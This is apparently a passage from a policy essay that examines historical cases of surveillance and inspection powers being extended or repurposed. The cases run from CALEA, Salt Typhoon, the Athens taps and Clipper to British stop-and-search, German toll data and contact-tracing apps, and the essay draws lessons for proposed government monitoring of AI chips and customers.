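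The duty to build wiretap interfaces did spread. Congress had excluded "information services" from CALEA, which seemed to leave out the internet. But the U.S. Code also lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, treat a company as a phone carrier if its service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. In early 2004 the FBI and other agencies asked the commission to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephony, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Details CALEA Obligations of Facilities-based Broadband Internet Access Providers* (2006).

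The commission agreed in 2005. In its order, published in the Federal Register (2005), it judged "substantial portion" by what each subscriber had replaced. A household that once went online through its phone line and then bought broadband had replaced part of its old phone service, even if it kept the phone for calls. This interpretation covered nearly every broadband company, and the FCC gave them until 14 May 2007 to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the order two to one in 2006. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had plainly excluded internet access.

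The FBI had a reasonable argument for the extension. People were moving their calls to the internet, and the police would otherwise have lost an ability that Congress had meant them to keep. Still, a few words in a definition let a regulator extend the duty to a new industry without a vote in Congress, much as the Commerce Department later extended its chip rules to remote access.

From 2010, American officials drafted proposals to require messaging and social media services to build in interception as well, but Congress never passed them. Documented cases of failed expansion are fairly rare, and this one suggests that the exclusion of information services still had some force where the commission could not get around it by interpretation.

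### Salt Typhoon

Congress intended the interception systems for police, but hackers later broke into them. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to American officials, work for the Chinese state. The group broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and, at several of them, into the systems that hold police wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The hackers stole call logs, a limited number of private communications, and some data covered by court-ordered police requests, according to an FBI (2025) appeal for information.

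The last item may matter most to a foreign intelligence service. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems include orders for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). If the copied data included such orders, China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching. The official would not say which of these systems the hackers had reached.

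People disagree about how far CALEA was to blame for the hack. The privacy group EPIC (2025) stated that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had forced companies to build. The FBI official said more cautiously that the hackers got into that system but did not necessarily enter the networks through it, and that forensic evidence at two companies showed them exploring other parts of the network first. The FBI account is better supported because it cites forensic findings. It implies that the mandated system was worth stealing from once the hackers were inside, but that they would probably have stolen call logs without it.

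Officials have since given much the same explanation of how the hackers got in. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said that intruders, including Salt Typhoon, still mostly get in through basic weaknesses. He estimated that the group's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries and said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are ‘still very much ongoing’* (2026). Many of the breached systems lacked proper activity logs, so investigators may never learn everything the hackers saw.

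CALEA's own security rule requires lawful authorisation and an employee's action before any interception. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted this rule as obliging carriers to secure their whole networks against intruders, but it withdrew that interpretation ten months later under a new chairman. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the law requires carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in one part of the network and does not cover how they manage the rest. It adds that carriers had meanwhile agreed to patch old equipment faster and tighten access. Commissioner Gomez dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), arguing that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

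The legal reading may well be right, but it has the odd result that a phone company must by law build the interception system, while the security of the network around it depends largely on voluntary commitments, state laws and disclosure rules for listed companies. Two senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have government and industry write security standards, but *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that these would also be voluntary.

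*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to pass mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. One weakness the report identified was an old signalling protocol, which a former official says the hackers used only for early reconnaissance.

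The government's side of the wiretap system was also breached. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating an intrusion into the network it uses to manage wiretaps, which held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The Justice Department classed the breach as a major incident, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) attributes it to hackers linked to China, though the department did not name anyone in its notice to Congress. A register of AI chips or cloud customers would be exposed in the same two places, at the companies that supply the data and at the agency that collects them.

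### The Athens phone taps

Salt Typhoon reached interception systems that were in daily use. In Athens, someone activated one that the phone company had never bought.

Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Basic parts of Ericsson's interception software came preinstalled. To use it, an operator had to pay millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). Vodafone had not bought these. But from about the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders used the dormant functions through software they had planted.

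Intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) lists the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, senior military and police officers, activists and journalists among the targets. Investigators eventually found the intruders' software in four exchanges.

Vodafone asked Ericsson why some text messages were not arriving, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapping software by chance while looking for the fault. An operator that buys the full interception product gets a management system that records each authorised tap, so staff can compare the record with what the exchanges are doing. Vodafone had no such record because it had no authorised taps, and the planted software hid its activity from the people who ran the exchanges. In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis says that logging and procedure were severely lacking.

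Vodafone then made the investigation harder. Its chief executive ordered the software removed, so investigators could no longer watch to see who was using it. The company also erased log data and destroyed the visitor sign-in books at one exchange, according to The Register (2007), and Greek regulators fined it €76 million. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the American embassy, but no court has established who was responsible.

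The Greek case is the closest match in the record to a standby capability in an AI chip, and it is evidence that equipment can be unsafe even while nobody is using it. If the system had been in daily use, the operator would have had a list of lawful taps, staff who knew what normal activity looked like, and a reason to look. In *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, the cryptographer Blaze (2007) took the affair as a sign that built-in interception attracts abuse. A more specific conclusion is that a monitoring function meant to be off needs regular checks to confirm that it is. An agency that had not used its chip monitoring for ten years might be reluctant to pay for those checks.

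### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, a year and a half before Congress passed CALEA. It wanted businesses and citizens to have encrypted phones that could still be tapped. The National Security Agency designed the chip. Each chip had its own key, and an office in the Commerce Department and another in the Treasury would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to listen would collect both halves.

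This was an early form of the split keys in current AI proposals, and it had the weakness that both holders answered to the same president. It also had a technical flaw. So that the police could tell which key they needed, the chip attached an identifying block of data to each conversation, and the chip at the other end refused to work without a valid block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, discovered that the test of validity was only 16 bits long. A random block therefore passed with a probability of

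1 ÷ 2¹⁶ = 1 ÷ 65,536.

A computer trying random blocks would find an acceptable one in about 42 minutes on average. Its owner could then use the government's cipher with an identifier that didn't lead the police to a key. Clipper would therefore have caught people who didn't know they had something to hide from it, or who didn't bother to hide it.

The chip failed mainly because the standard was voluntary, and companies and individuals could get strong encryption elsewhere without giving the American government a spare key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy it. The government became the main buyer, and by 1996 it had moved on to other plans.

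Clipper shows that a capability can be stopped before it spreads, at a time when the same administration was getting a wiretap law, CALEA, through Congress. Phone companies had to obey CALEA or pay fines, and their customers could not see the result in the phones they bought, whereas Clipper was a product that had to compete for buyers. Hardly anyone had a phone that contained Clipper's keys, so there is no evidence of how the keys would have been used.

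### UNSCOM in Iraq

Unlike wiretaps, weapons inspections usually require a state to let the inspectors in. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accepted this as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at short notice, and they installed cameras and sensors at suspect sites.

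UNSCOM had no intelligence service. Governments lent it most of its staff, and the United States supplied photographs from its U-2 spy planes. Iraq moved documents and equipment to hide them from the inspectors, and it did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995. In 1996 UNSCOM therefore began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi security forces it suspected of hiding the material. This method was aggressive, but it served the commission's purpose.

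In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had been using UNSCOM's access for its own intelligence work. Barton Gellman gave the most detailed account in the Washington Post that March. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The United States used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for about three years without telling the commission. Much of what it heard had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. American officials maintained that their intelligence support had been for UNSCOM's benefit.

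The disclosures were only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had stopped cooperating in the autumn of 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. But Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the disclosures supported that accusation. Russia, France and China would no longer support the commission's return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were United Nations employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give him intelligence but would get none in exchange.

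UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM's had left. In between, foreign governments had little first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The hidden antennas helped to discredit the one institution that could have checked the claims used to justify the war, though it would be too much to blame the war on them. The people who installed them probably never weighed the damage to the inspectors' credibility.

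### Nuclear safeguards and the test-ban network

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear sites for more than half a century without a comparable scandal, though it has faced accusations. Its task is narrow. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras to make sure nobody has diverted enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

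The standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency drew up in the early 1970s, requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to other states, apart from what its governing board needs to judge compliance, and it may publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. Inside the agency, information goes to the staff who need it. A state can also reject individual inspectors. The confidentiality rules protect the details better than the conclusions, since the agency's restricted reports on countries such as Iran regularly reach journalists.

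Inspections still grew after the Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. The protocol applies only in states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but some of the states that worry other governments most have not.

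Iran is the hardest case for the confidentiality rules. It has accused the agency of leaking information, including details about Iranian scientists, that helped its enemies, and it suspended cooperation in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran has not publicly proved the accusation, and it had other reasons to shut inspectors out. But as in Iraq, the belief that inspectors serve a hostile power can damage the inspection regime whether or not it is true.

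The monitoring network for nuclear tests has openly been put to other uses. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 stations to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of the stations are running. Instruments that can detect an underground test also detect earthquakes.

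On 26 December 2004 a tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, many of them hours after the earthquake that caused it. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests had recorded the earthquake, but had no arrangement for sending its data to tsunami warning centres. Member states allowed a trial within months. In November 2006 they approved a permanent system under which recognised centres sign an agreement and receive data almost as soon as the stations record them. In 2017, the network's underwater microphones picked up a sound that helped searchers look for the missing Argentine submarine *San Juan*.

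Sharing the network's data with warning centres meets Koops's test for a defensible new use, because the states that ran the network discussed the change, named the new users and set conditions before the data moved. It was also an easy case, because almost nobody is worse off when a warning centre learns about an earthquake. If AI customer records were shared with tax inspectors under the same procedure, the customers would still object.

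### The routes these cases took

Not every case fits only one route. UNSCOM fits three, because the Americans were new users of its access, had their own purpose, and acted without its permission.

| Case | Route | Who was in a position to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CALEA's extension to broadband | Wider targets | The courts and Congress |
| Salt Typhoon | Unauthorised use | Nobody, until the companies discovered it |
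| Athens | Unauthorised use | Nobody, until text messages failed |
| Clipper | None, because it never spread | Customers |
| UNSCOM | New purpose, new users, unauthorised use | Iraq, by keeping inspectors out |
| Additional Protocol | Wider targets | Each state, for itself |
| Tsunami warning | New purpose, new users | The treaty's member states |

In the two hacking cases, better logs and regular inspection would have helped more than legal rules. Where the change was made openly, much depended on whether those it exposed had any say. States could turn down the Additional Protocol and buyers could turn down Clipper, but broadband customers had no say.

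Arms inspection is a weak analogy for national AI monitoring when it comes to confidentiality. A government that distrusts inspectors can expel them, as Iraq and Iran did, and the threat of expulsion gives an inspection agency a strong reason to keep that government's secrets. A company that rents chips in its own country cannot make such a threat. An AI treaty between rival states might therefore produce the same restraint as nuclear safeguards, but copying the confidentiality rules alone would not produce it in a national chip registry.

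The defeat of Clipper may not be repeatable either. Its critics won because other encryption was easy to get. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so if a law required all of them to include a monitoring processor, customers who objected would have almost no alternative. But these customers are fewer and richer than phone users were, and the chip makers can lobby in ways phone users could not.

The data also differ. Seismic readings and plutonium measurements would rarely help an ordinary detective, which may explain as much as any rule does why no police force has tried to get them. Cloud customer records and chatbot conversations would interest police more.

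None of the seven cases tests the promise that matters most for AI, which is to keep a lawful monitoring system unused until an emergency. American police were meant to use wiretaps every week, and the weapons inspectors were meant to carry out inspections without waiting for an emergency. The Athens software did sit idle, but because Vodafone happened not to have paid for it, and nobody had promised to guard it.

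## Security powers and official records turned to ordinary policing

A power to search people without suspicion is a closer test of that promise. Police in Great Britain held it for more than six years before first using it. It replaced a broader power that they had used about 256,000 times in a single year.

### Searches without suspicion in Britain

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 allowed a senior officer to designate an area where police could stop and search anyone, without suspicion, for items that a terrorist might use. The senior officer only had to consider the designation "expedient" for preventing terrorism. A designation lapsed after 48 hours unless the Home Secretary confirmed it, and lasted at most 28 days. But officers could renew it, and from 2001 the Metropolitan Police kept all of Greater London designated for years.

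Official statistics show 33,177 of these searches in England and Wales in 2004–05 and 117,278 in 2007–08. Searches peaked at about 256,000 in 2008–09, a figure that includes Scotland. A year later, about one search in 200 led to an arrest, none of them for terrorism. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, reported that none of the searches had ever related to a terrorism offence, so there were no terrorism convictions. The police argued that the searches deterred attackers, an effect that conviction figures can't measure.

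In September 2003, police near an arms fair in London's Docklands used section 44 to search Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protests. They found nothing connected with terrorism. British courts upheld the searches, but on 12 January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* that they violated the right to respect for private life, because the law gave police too much discretion and had too few safeguards against abuse. The judges noted that the Home Secretary could refuse or shorten a designation but had apparently never done so. In June 2010 the Home Office disclosed that police had run 40 operations unlawfully, mostly because the designations exceeded the 28-day limit, a mistake that checking the dates would have caught.

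In July 2010 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, told police to stop using section 44 to search people without suspicion. Its replacement, section 47A, took effect in 2011. To authorise searches in an area, a senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the authorisation necessary to prevent it. The area may be no larger than necessary, and the authorisation can last no more than 14 days. Police in Great Britain did not use the new power after the murder of a soldier in Woolwich in 2013, or after the attacks in Westminster, Manchester and London Bridge in 2017. They first used it in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green, and searched 128 people.

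The Strasbourg court's judgment caused only part of the decline. Searches had already fallen by 60%, to 101,248, in the year to March 2010, which ended eleven weeks after the judgment. The Metropolitan Police had begun to restrict its use of the power in 2009 after heavy criticism. About 100,000 searches a year remained, and the legal change ended those. Searches under section 60 of a 1994 public order act, the other main police power to search without suspicion, also fell over the next few years, so police did not simply switch to that power.

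Section 47A is therefore good evidence that a strict trigger can keep a power unused until it is needed. But street searches are easier to restrain than AI monitoring because they take officers' time and the people searched know about them.

### Council surveillance and the 2012 reform

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) gave British public bodies a legal procedure for covert surveillance. It covered ordinary crime from the start, although newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. It let local councils carry out "directed surveillance", such as following someone or watching a house, if one of their own managers approved.

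In February 2008 Poole Borough Council, on the south coast of England, had officials follow Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of the school they had applied to. The family did live there. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful because it was neither necessary nor proportionate. Other councils had used the same powers against people suspected of littering or letting their dogs foul the pavement.

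Parliament tightened the rules in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Since November of that year, a council in England or Wales has needed a magistrate's approval for directed surveillance. The suspected offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or involve selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

Official figures give only an upper limit on council authorisations just before the reform. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2012) records 6,455 authorisations outside law enforcement in 2011–12. The Department for Work and Pensions, which investigates benefit fraud, granted 4,309 of them. Councils, regulators and the other bodies that replied granted the remaining 2,146, but about a tenth of bodies did not reply. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) took over the inspections in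 2017 and counted 233 council authorisations between April and December, or about 310 a year.

| Who authorised the surveillance | 2011–12 | 2017, yearly rate | Change | Did the magistrate rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement | 12,015 | 5,989 | −50% | No |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 4,309 | At most 1,244 (all other public bodies) | At least −71% | No |
| Councils | At most about 2,150 | 310 | Up to −86% | Yes, except in Scotland |

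The number of council authorisations then stayed about the same. IPCO reported 318 for 2018, but its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* revised this to 309 and gave 327 for 2019.

Council use fell faster than use by the police or the department, but the other rows show falls too. If council use had fallen only at the police rate, there would have been about 1,070 authorisations in 2017, and at the department's rate about 620. The reform therefore seems to explain a few hundred fewer authorisations a year, and perhaps not all of those. Between 2014 and 2016 the government also moved the investigation of housing-benefit fraud from councils to the department, which removed one of the councils' main reasons to watch people. IPCO lists the change in the law among several possible reasons for the decline, along with closer work with the police and smaller budgets. It also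 worried that councils might come to use the power too little.

Many councils had become reluctant to use their covert surveillance powers before the reform took effect. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner, Sir Christopher Rose, attributed this to hostile press coverage and uncertainty about the new law. He thought councils might be investigating less or relying on open methods, but he feared that some were carrying out covert surveillance without authorisation. RIPA protects an authorised operation from legal challenge, but does not make every unauthorised one a crime. Authorisations can therefore fall while unrecorded surveillance continues.

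Rose also refused a Home Office request to report on how magistrates handled the applications, because the law excluded judges from his remit and he did not have the staff to review thousands of magistrates. His inspectors could still examine the councils, but they could not assess how carefully the magistrates questioned them.

The magistrate's approval and the minimum offence took effect at the same time, so the figures don't show how much difference each one made. The threshold clearly excludes littering and dog fouling, which carry only fines. It might not exclude a case like Poole's, because a prosecutor could treat a false school application as fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. The family's only protection would then be the magistrate's view of what is proportionate.

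### Secret searches under the PATRIOT Act

Police use of another American security power grew enormously, although a judge had to approve each use. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets investigators search a home or office and tell the occupant later. A judge must find that immediate notice could do harm, for example by causing a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Some courts had already allowed such searches, but their legality was uncertain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*.

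Congress has required yearly figures on delayed-notice search warrants since the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report*. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2020 with earlier ones from Common Dreams (2014), which quotes privacy advocate Mark Jaycox's analysis of the courts' report.

| Period | Total | Drugs | Terrorism |
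|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to April 2003 | 47 searches | Not given | Not given |
| Year to September 2013 | 11,129 requests | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |
| Year to September 2020 | Close to 20,000 warrants | More than 70% | Fewer than 250 investigations (about 1%) |

The totals are not fully comparable because the courts' reports also cover requests to extend a delay, and the 2020 total leaves out more than 10,000 extensions. Some of the growth may also come from a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that attaching a GPS tracker to a car is a search. The ruling gave police more reason to get warrants for trackers, and they normally notify the driver only after the tracking has ended. Terrorism's share is still very small despite these issues.

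Jaycox regards these figures as proof that a tool for exceptional cases has become an everyday one. The public may well have understood the law that way in 2001, and its title refers to terrorism, but section 213 covered evidence of any federal crime from the start. The agents who used it against drug dealers were acting within the law, and the judges who approved their requests had no reason to ask about terrorism. Unlike several other PATRIOT Act powers, section 213 had no expiry date.

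Publishing the figures did not reduce the searches. Congress added the duty to report in 2006. Requests then nearly tripled in three years, according to Common Dreams, and kept rising. Statistics can inform a legislature that wants to restrict a power, but Congress saw these every year and did not change the rule. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) lists the reporting duty as the provision's only amendment after 2001.

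### The German ban on other uses of toll data

Police have wanted data from Germany's lorry toll for more than twenty years. An on-board device uses satellite signals to record which motorways a lorry has driven on, and cameras on gantries check that drivers have paid. The company Toll Collect runs the system for the government.

The original law allowed Toll Collect and the authorities to use the data only for the toll. But on 21 August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data to help police find a stolen lorry. The court interpreted the restriction narrowly, in light of police powers over telecommunications data. Drivers did not start paying the toll until 1 January 2005, 16 months after the order, according to the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006).

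The federal data protection commissioner asked parliament to close the gap, which it did in 2004. The added sentence forbids anyone to transmit, use or seize the data under any other law. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, concludes that the amended toll law overrides both the general data protection law, which has an exception for criminal investigations, and the code of criminal procedure. This makes the German rule much stronger than ordinary purpose limitation.

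Its first serious test came in 2005, when investigators could not use toll data to pursue a lorry driver who had killed someone with his vehicle. The interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to open the data to the police. *Freiberg* (2005), a statement by the police union Gewerkschaft der Polizei, supported this for terrorism and other very serious crimes, but not for minor ones. The ministry started work on a bill, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. The group objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that nobody used the data for anything else.

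The research service thought the ban might be unconstitutional if toll data were the only possible way to solve a killing, because the state has a duty to prosecute serious crimes. It did not think toll data were the only way in the 2005 case. It still suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law closer to the general rules, but parliament kept the ban.

Another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, tried again during coalition talks in November 2013, according to The Local's *Friedrich* (2013). Thomas Strobl, the interior minister of Baden-Württemberg, did so in June 2017, and reportedly said that data protection must not become an accomplice to murder. He had a strong example, because days earlier police had arrested a lorry driver for the murder of a jogger near Freiburg, and toll data from Austria had helped to identify the driver. The state's data protection commissioner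 replied in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017) by calling for an open and factual debate.

The ban has outlasted all these attempts. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2021) extended it to a new flow of data from private toll providers. The latest amendment, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and leaves the ban in place. Toll Collect's *Data protection* states that investigators have no access for any purpose.

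Even so, traffic-related uses have grown. The 2021 bill broadened a permission to compile "business statistics" to cover "statistical purposes", and Toll Collect now also analyses pseudonymised journeys to improve traffic flow and road safety. The 2025 amendment lets toll inspectors read more data from the device in the lorry, including up to ten hours of its operating history. These changes give the system more data but don't give the police access to it. Toll Collect also deletes toll data after 120 days at most, which limits what a future government could search if it lifted the ban.

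The ban protected lorry toll data but did not prevent the surveillance of motorway traffic. Between 2008 and 2013, a driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Because the police could not use the toll records, they set up their own scanners to record the number plates of passing traffic, and they caught him. An answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag shows that opposition politicians later asked how many plates the police had scanned.

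### American tax and health records in immigration enforcement

American agencies collect records on nearly everyone to administer taxes, pensions and health insurance. In 2025 the federal government began to use more of these records to find people to deport. On 7 April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security gained access to tax data, according to Techdirt's *How The Government Is Quietly Repurposing Everyone's Data For Surveillance*. A national register of AI customers would be a similar kind of record, although these existing systems were not built for emergencies.

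The main general safeguard is the Privacy Act of 1974. *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025) traces the act to a government committee that studied computer databases in the early 1970s. The committee worried less about intruders than about authorized staff using the data for other purposes. The act restricts sharing between agencies, but it has many exceptions, and agencies can define "routine uses" of their own records. It covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect most of the people immigration officers are looking for.

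Courts were reluctant to enforce the Privacy Act before anyone could show harm. In March 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly declined to deny staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, access to Treasury payment records. She wrote that a greater risk of leaks was not enough to justify such an order. Another judge blocked the team's access to most Social Security records, partly because the team had not shown why it needed them, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in June 2025.

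Tax records have stronger protection. A 1976 law makes them confidential unless a listed exception applies, and one exception lets the IRS give certain information to investigators of non-tax crimes. The April 2025 agreement relied on this exception. A judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May because its written terms complied with the law, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026.

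In the summer of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. Judge Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in November after finding that the IRS had not checked whether the requests met the legal conditions. For example, a request must already include the taxpayer's address, and many lacked a usable one. In February 2026 she put the number of violations at about 42,695. That month a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it had received.

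In August 2025 a judge in California stopped immigration authorities from using the suing states' data from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed them to use basic details such as addresses, because an older immigration law entitled them to this information, but he kept the block on medical and other sensitive data.

Even a successful lawsuit would cut off only one source of addresses. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), ICE has hired 13 companies to locate people with help from commercial data brokers. Each company may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a combined maximum of 650,000, nearly 14 times the number of addresses the IRS handed over. ICE's own platform, ImmigrationOS, combines government records with commercial data to choose whom to pursue. Mackler also found that ICE operated about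 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the department's public inventory listed only 23.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Case | Recorded use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge approves each use | Section 213 | 47 in the first 19 months, close to 20,000 in 2020 | The judge need not ask whether the case involves terrorism |
| A magistrate's approval and a minimum offence | Councils under RIPA | At most about 2,150 in 2011–12, about 310 in 2017 | Unauthorised surveillance is not counted |
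| Repeal and a narrower replacement | Section 44 | About 256,000 in 2008–09, then none in Great Britain from 2011 until September 2017 | It came after years of heavy use |
| Absolute statutory ban | German toll data | A seizure order in 2003, no known police access since the 2004 ban | Parliament can repeal it, and police can collect similar data themselves |
| Secrecy with listed exceptions | American tax records | About 47,000 addresses in August 2025 | Officials first decide for themselves whether an exception applies |

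Outside approval did little where the law gave the approver few grounds to refuse. American judges approved thousands of secret drug searches because the law allowed them, and successive Home Secretaries confirmed the designation of London because "expedient" covers almost anything. A magistrate has more grounds to refuse and can reject surveillance that is out of proportion to the offence. The extra paperwork and a trip to court may also discourage weak requests.

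Limiting section 213 to serious crimes would have made little difference, because drug trafficking is a serious crime by any usual standard. Limiting it to terrorism would have cut the number of requests in 2013 from 11,129 to 51. When a power is created for a particular danger, it is therefore better to limit it by type of case than by seriousness. Section 47A shows that such a limit can work when it also requires a specific threat.

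The German ban comes closest to showing that a safeguard works, because police and ministers repeatedly asked for the data and did not get it. A court found a way around the general promise of exclusive use, but the later text specifically ruled out seizure under other laws. The ban also has constitutional support, because Germany's Constitutional Court requires parliament to define precisely how the state may use personal data that it forces people to provide. A country without such a rule could copy the ban's wording, but a later majority might find it easier to repeal.

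Court rulings after the fact can come too late. More than six years passed between the search of Gillan and Quinton and the judgment in their favour, and police made over half a million more searches in the meantime. The tax case moved much faster, but the IRS had already handed over the addresses. A court can end a search power, but an order not to use copied records works only if the agency obeys it and somebody can check.

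## Contact tracing: one purpose, several designs

Starting in 2020, dozens of governments built systems to find people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19, and they could choose how much data to record. The systems had the same purpose and appeared at about the same time, but their designs differed, so comparing what happened when police wanted the data comes close to a natural experiment. It falls short of one because a government that wants its police to have data may choose a different design from one that doesn't.

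### How the apps worked

Suppose Anna and Ben, who both have a tracing app, sit next to each other on a train for half an hour. Each phone broadcasts a short code over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives. The codes change regularly so a stranger with a receiver cannot track a phone. Two days later, Anna tests positive.

Singapore's TraceTogether app used a central government server, which issued the codes and could link each to a registered phone number. According to the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group's *Factsheet on TraceTogether* (2020), the phone estimated the distance and length of each encounter and kept an encrypted log for 21 days. If Anna uploads her log, the health ministry decodes it, finds Ben and calls him, and the ministry then has a record that they met.

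Apple and Google built a decentralised design into their phone operating systems. Anna's phone makes its own codes from secret keys that change daily. After her positive test, she sends those keys to a server, and every other phone with the app downloads them. Ben's phone uses the keys to recompute Anna's codes, matches some of them to codes it received earlier, and warns him. The server holds no record of their meeting, and the health ministry does not learn that Ben was exposed unless he comes forward. Police who seized both phones might still be able to reconstruct the meeting.

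Many governments also used check-in systems, which record who visited a restaurant or shop. These are more useful to a detective because they list possible witnesses.

| | Central app | Decentralised app | Check-in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | TraceTogether, Australia's COVIDSafe | Germany's Corona-Warn-App | Germany's Luca, Western Australia's SafeWA |
| Data | Codes that the state can link to people | Codes that the state cannot link to people | Names, phone numbers, place and time |
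| Where matching happens | Health ministry | Each user's phone | Health office |
| What the state can retrieve | Contacts of anyone who hands over a log | No list of contacts | Everyone who checked in at a venue |

### Singapore's promise of health use only

In *TraceTogether Programme*, Balakrishnan (2020), the minister in charge, told Singapore's parliament that officials used TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. Seven months later, a member of parliament asked whether the data would be used in criminal investigations. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021), a junior minister, confirmed on 4 January 2021 that police could obtain it, like any other data, under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought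 of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

The police had this power before the app existed, so the promise was wrong from the start. Nobody had expanded the system or changed the law.

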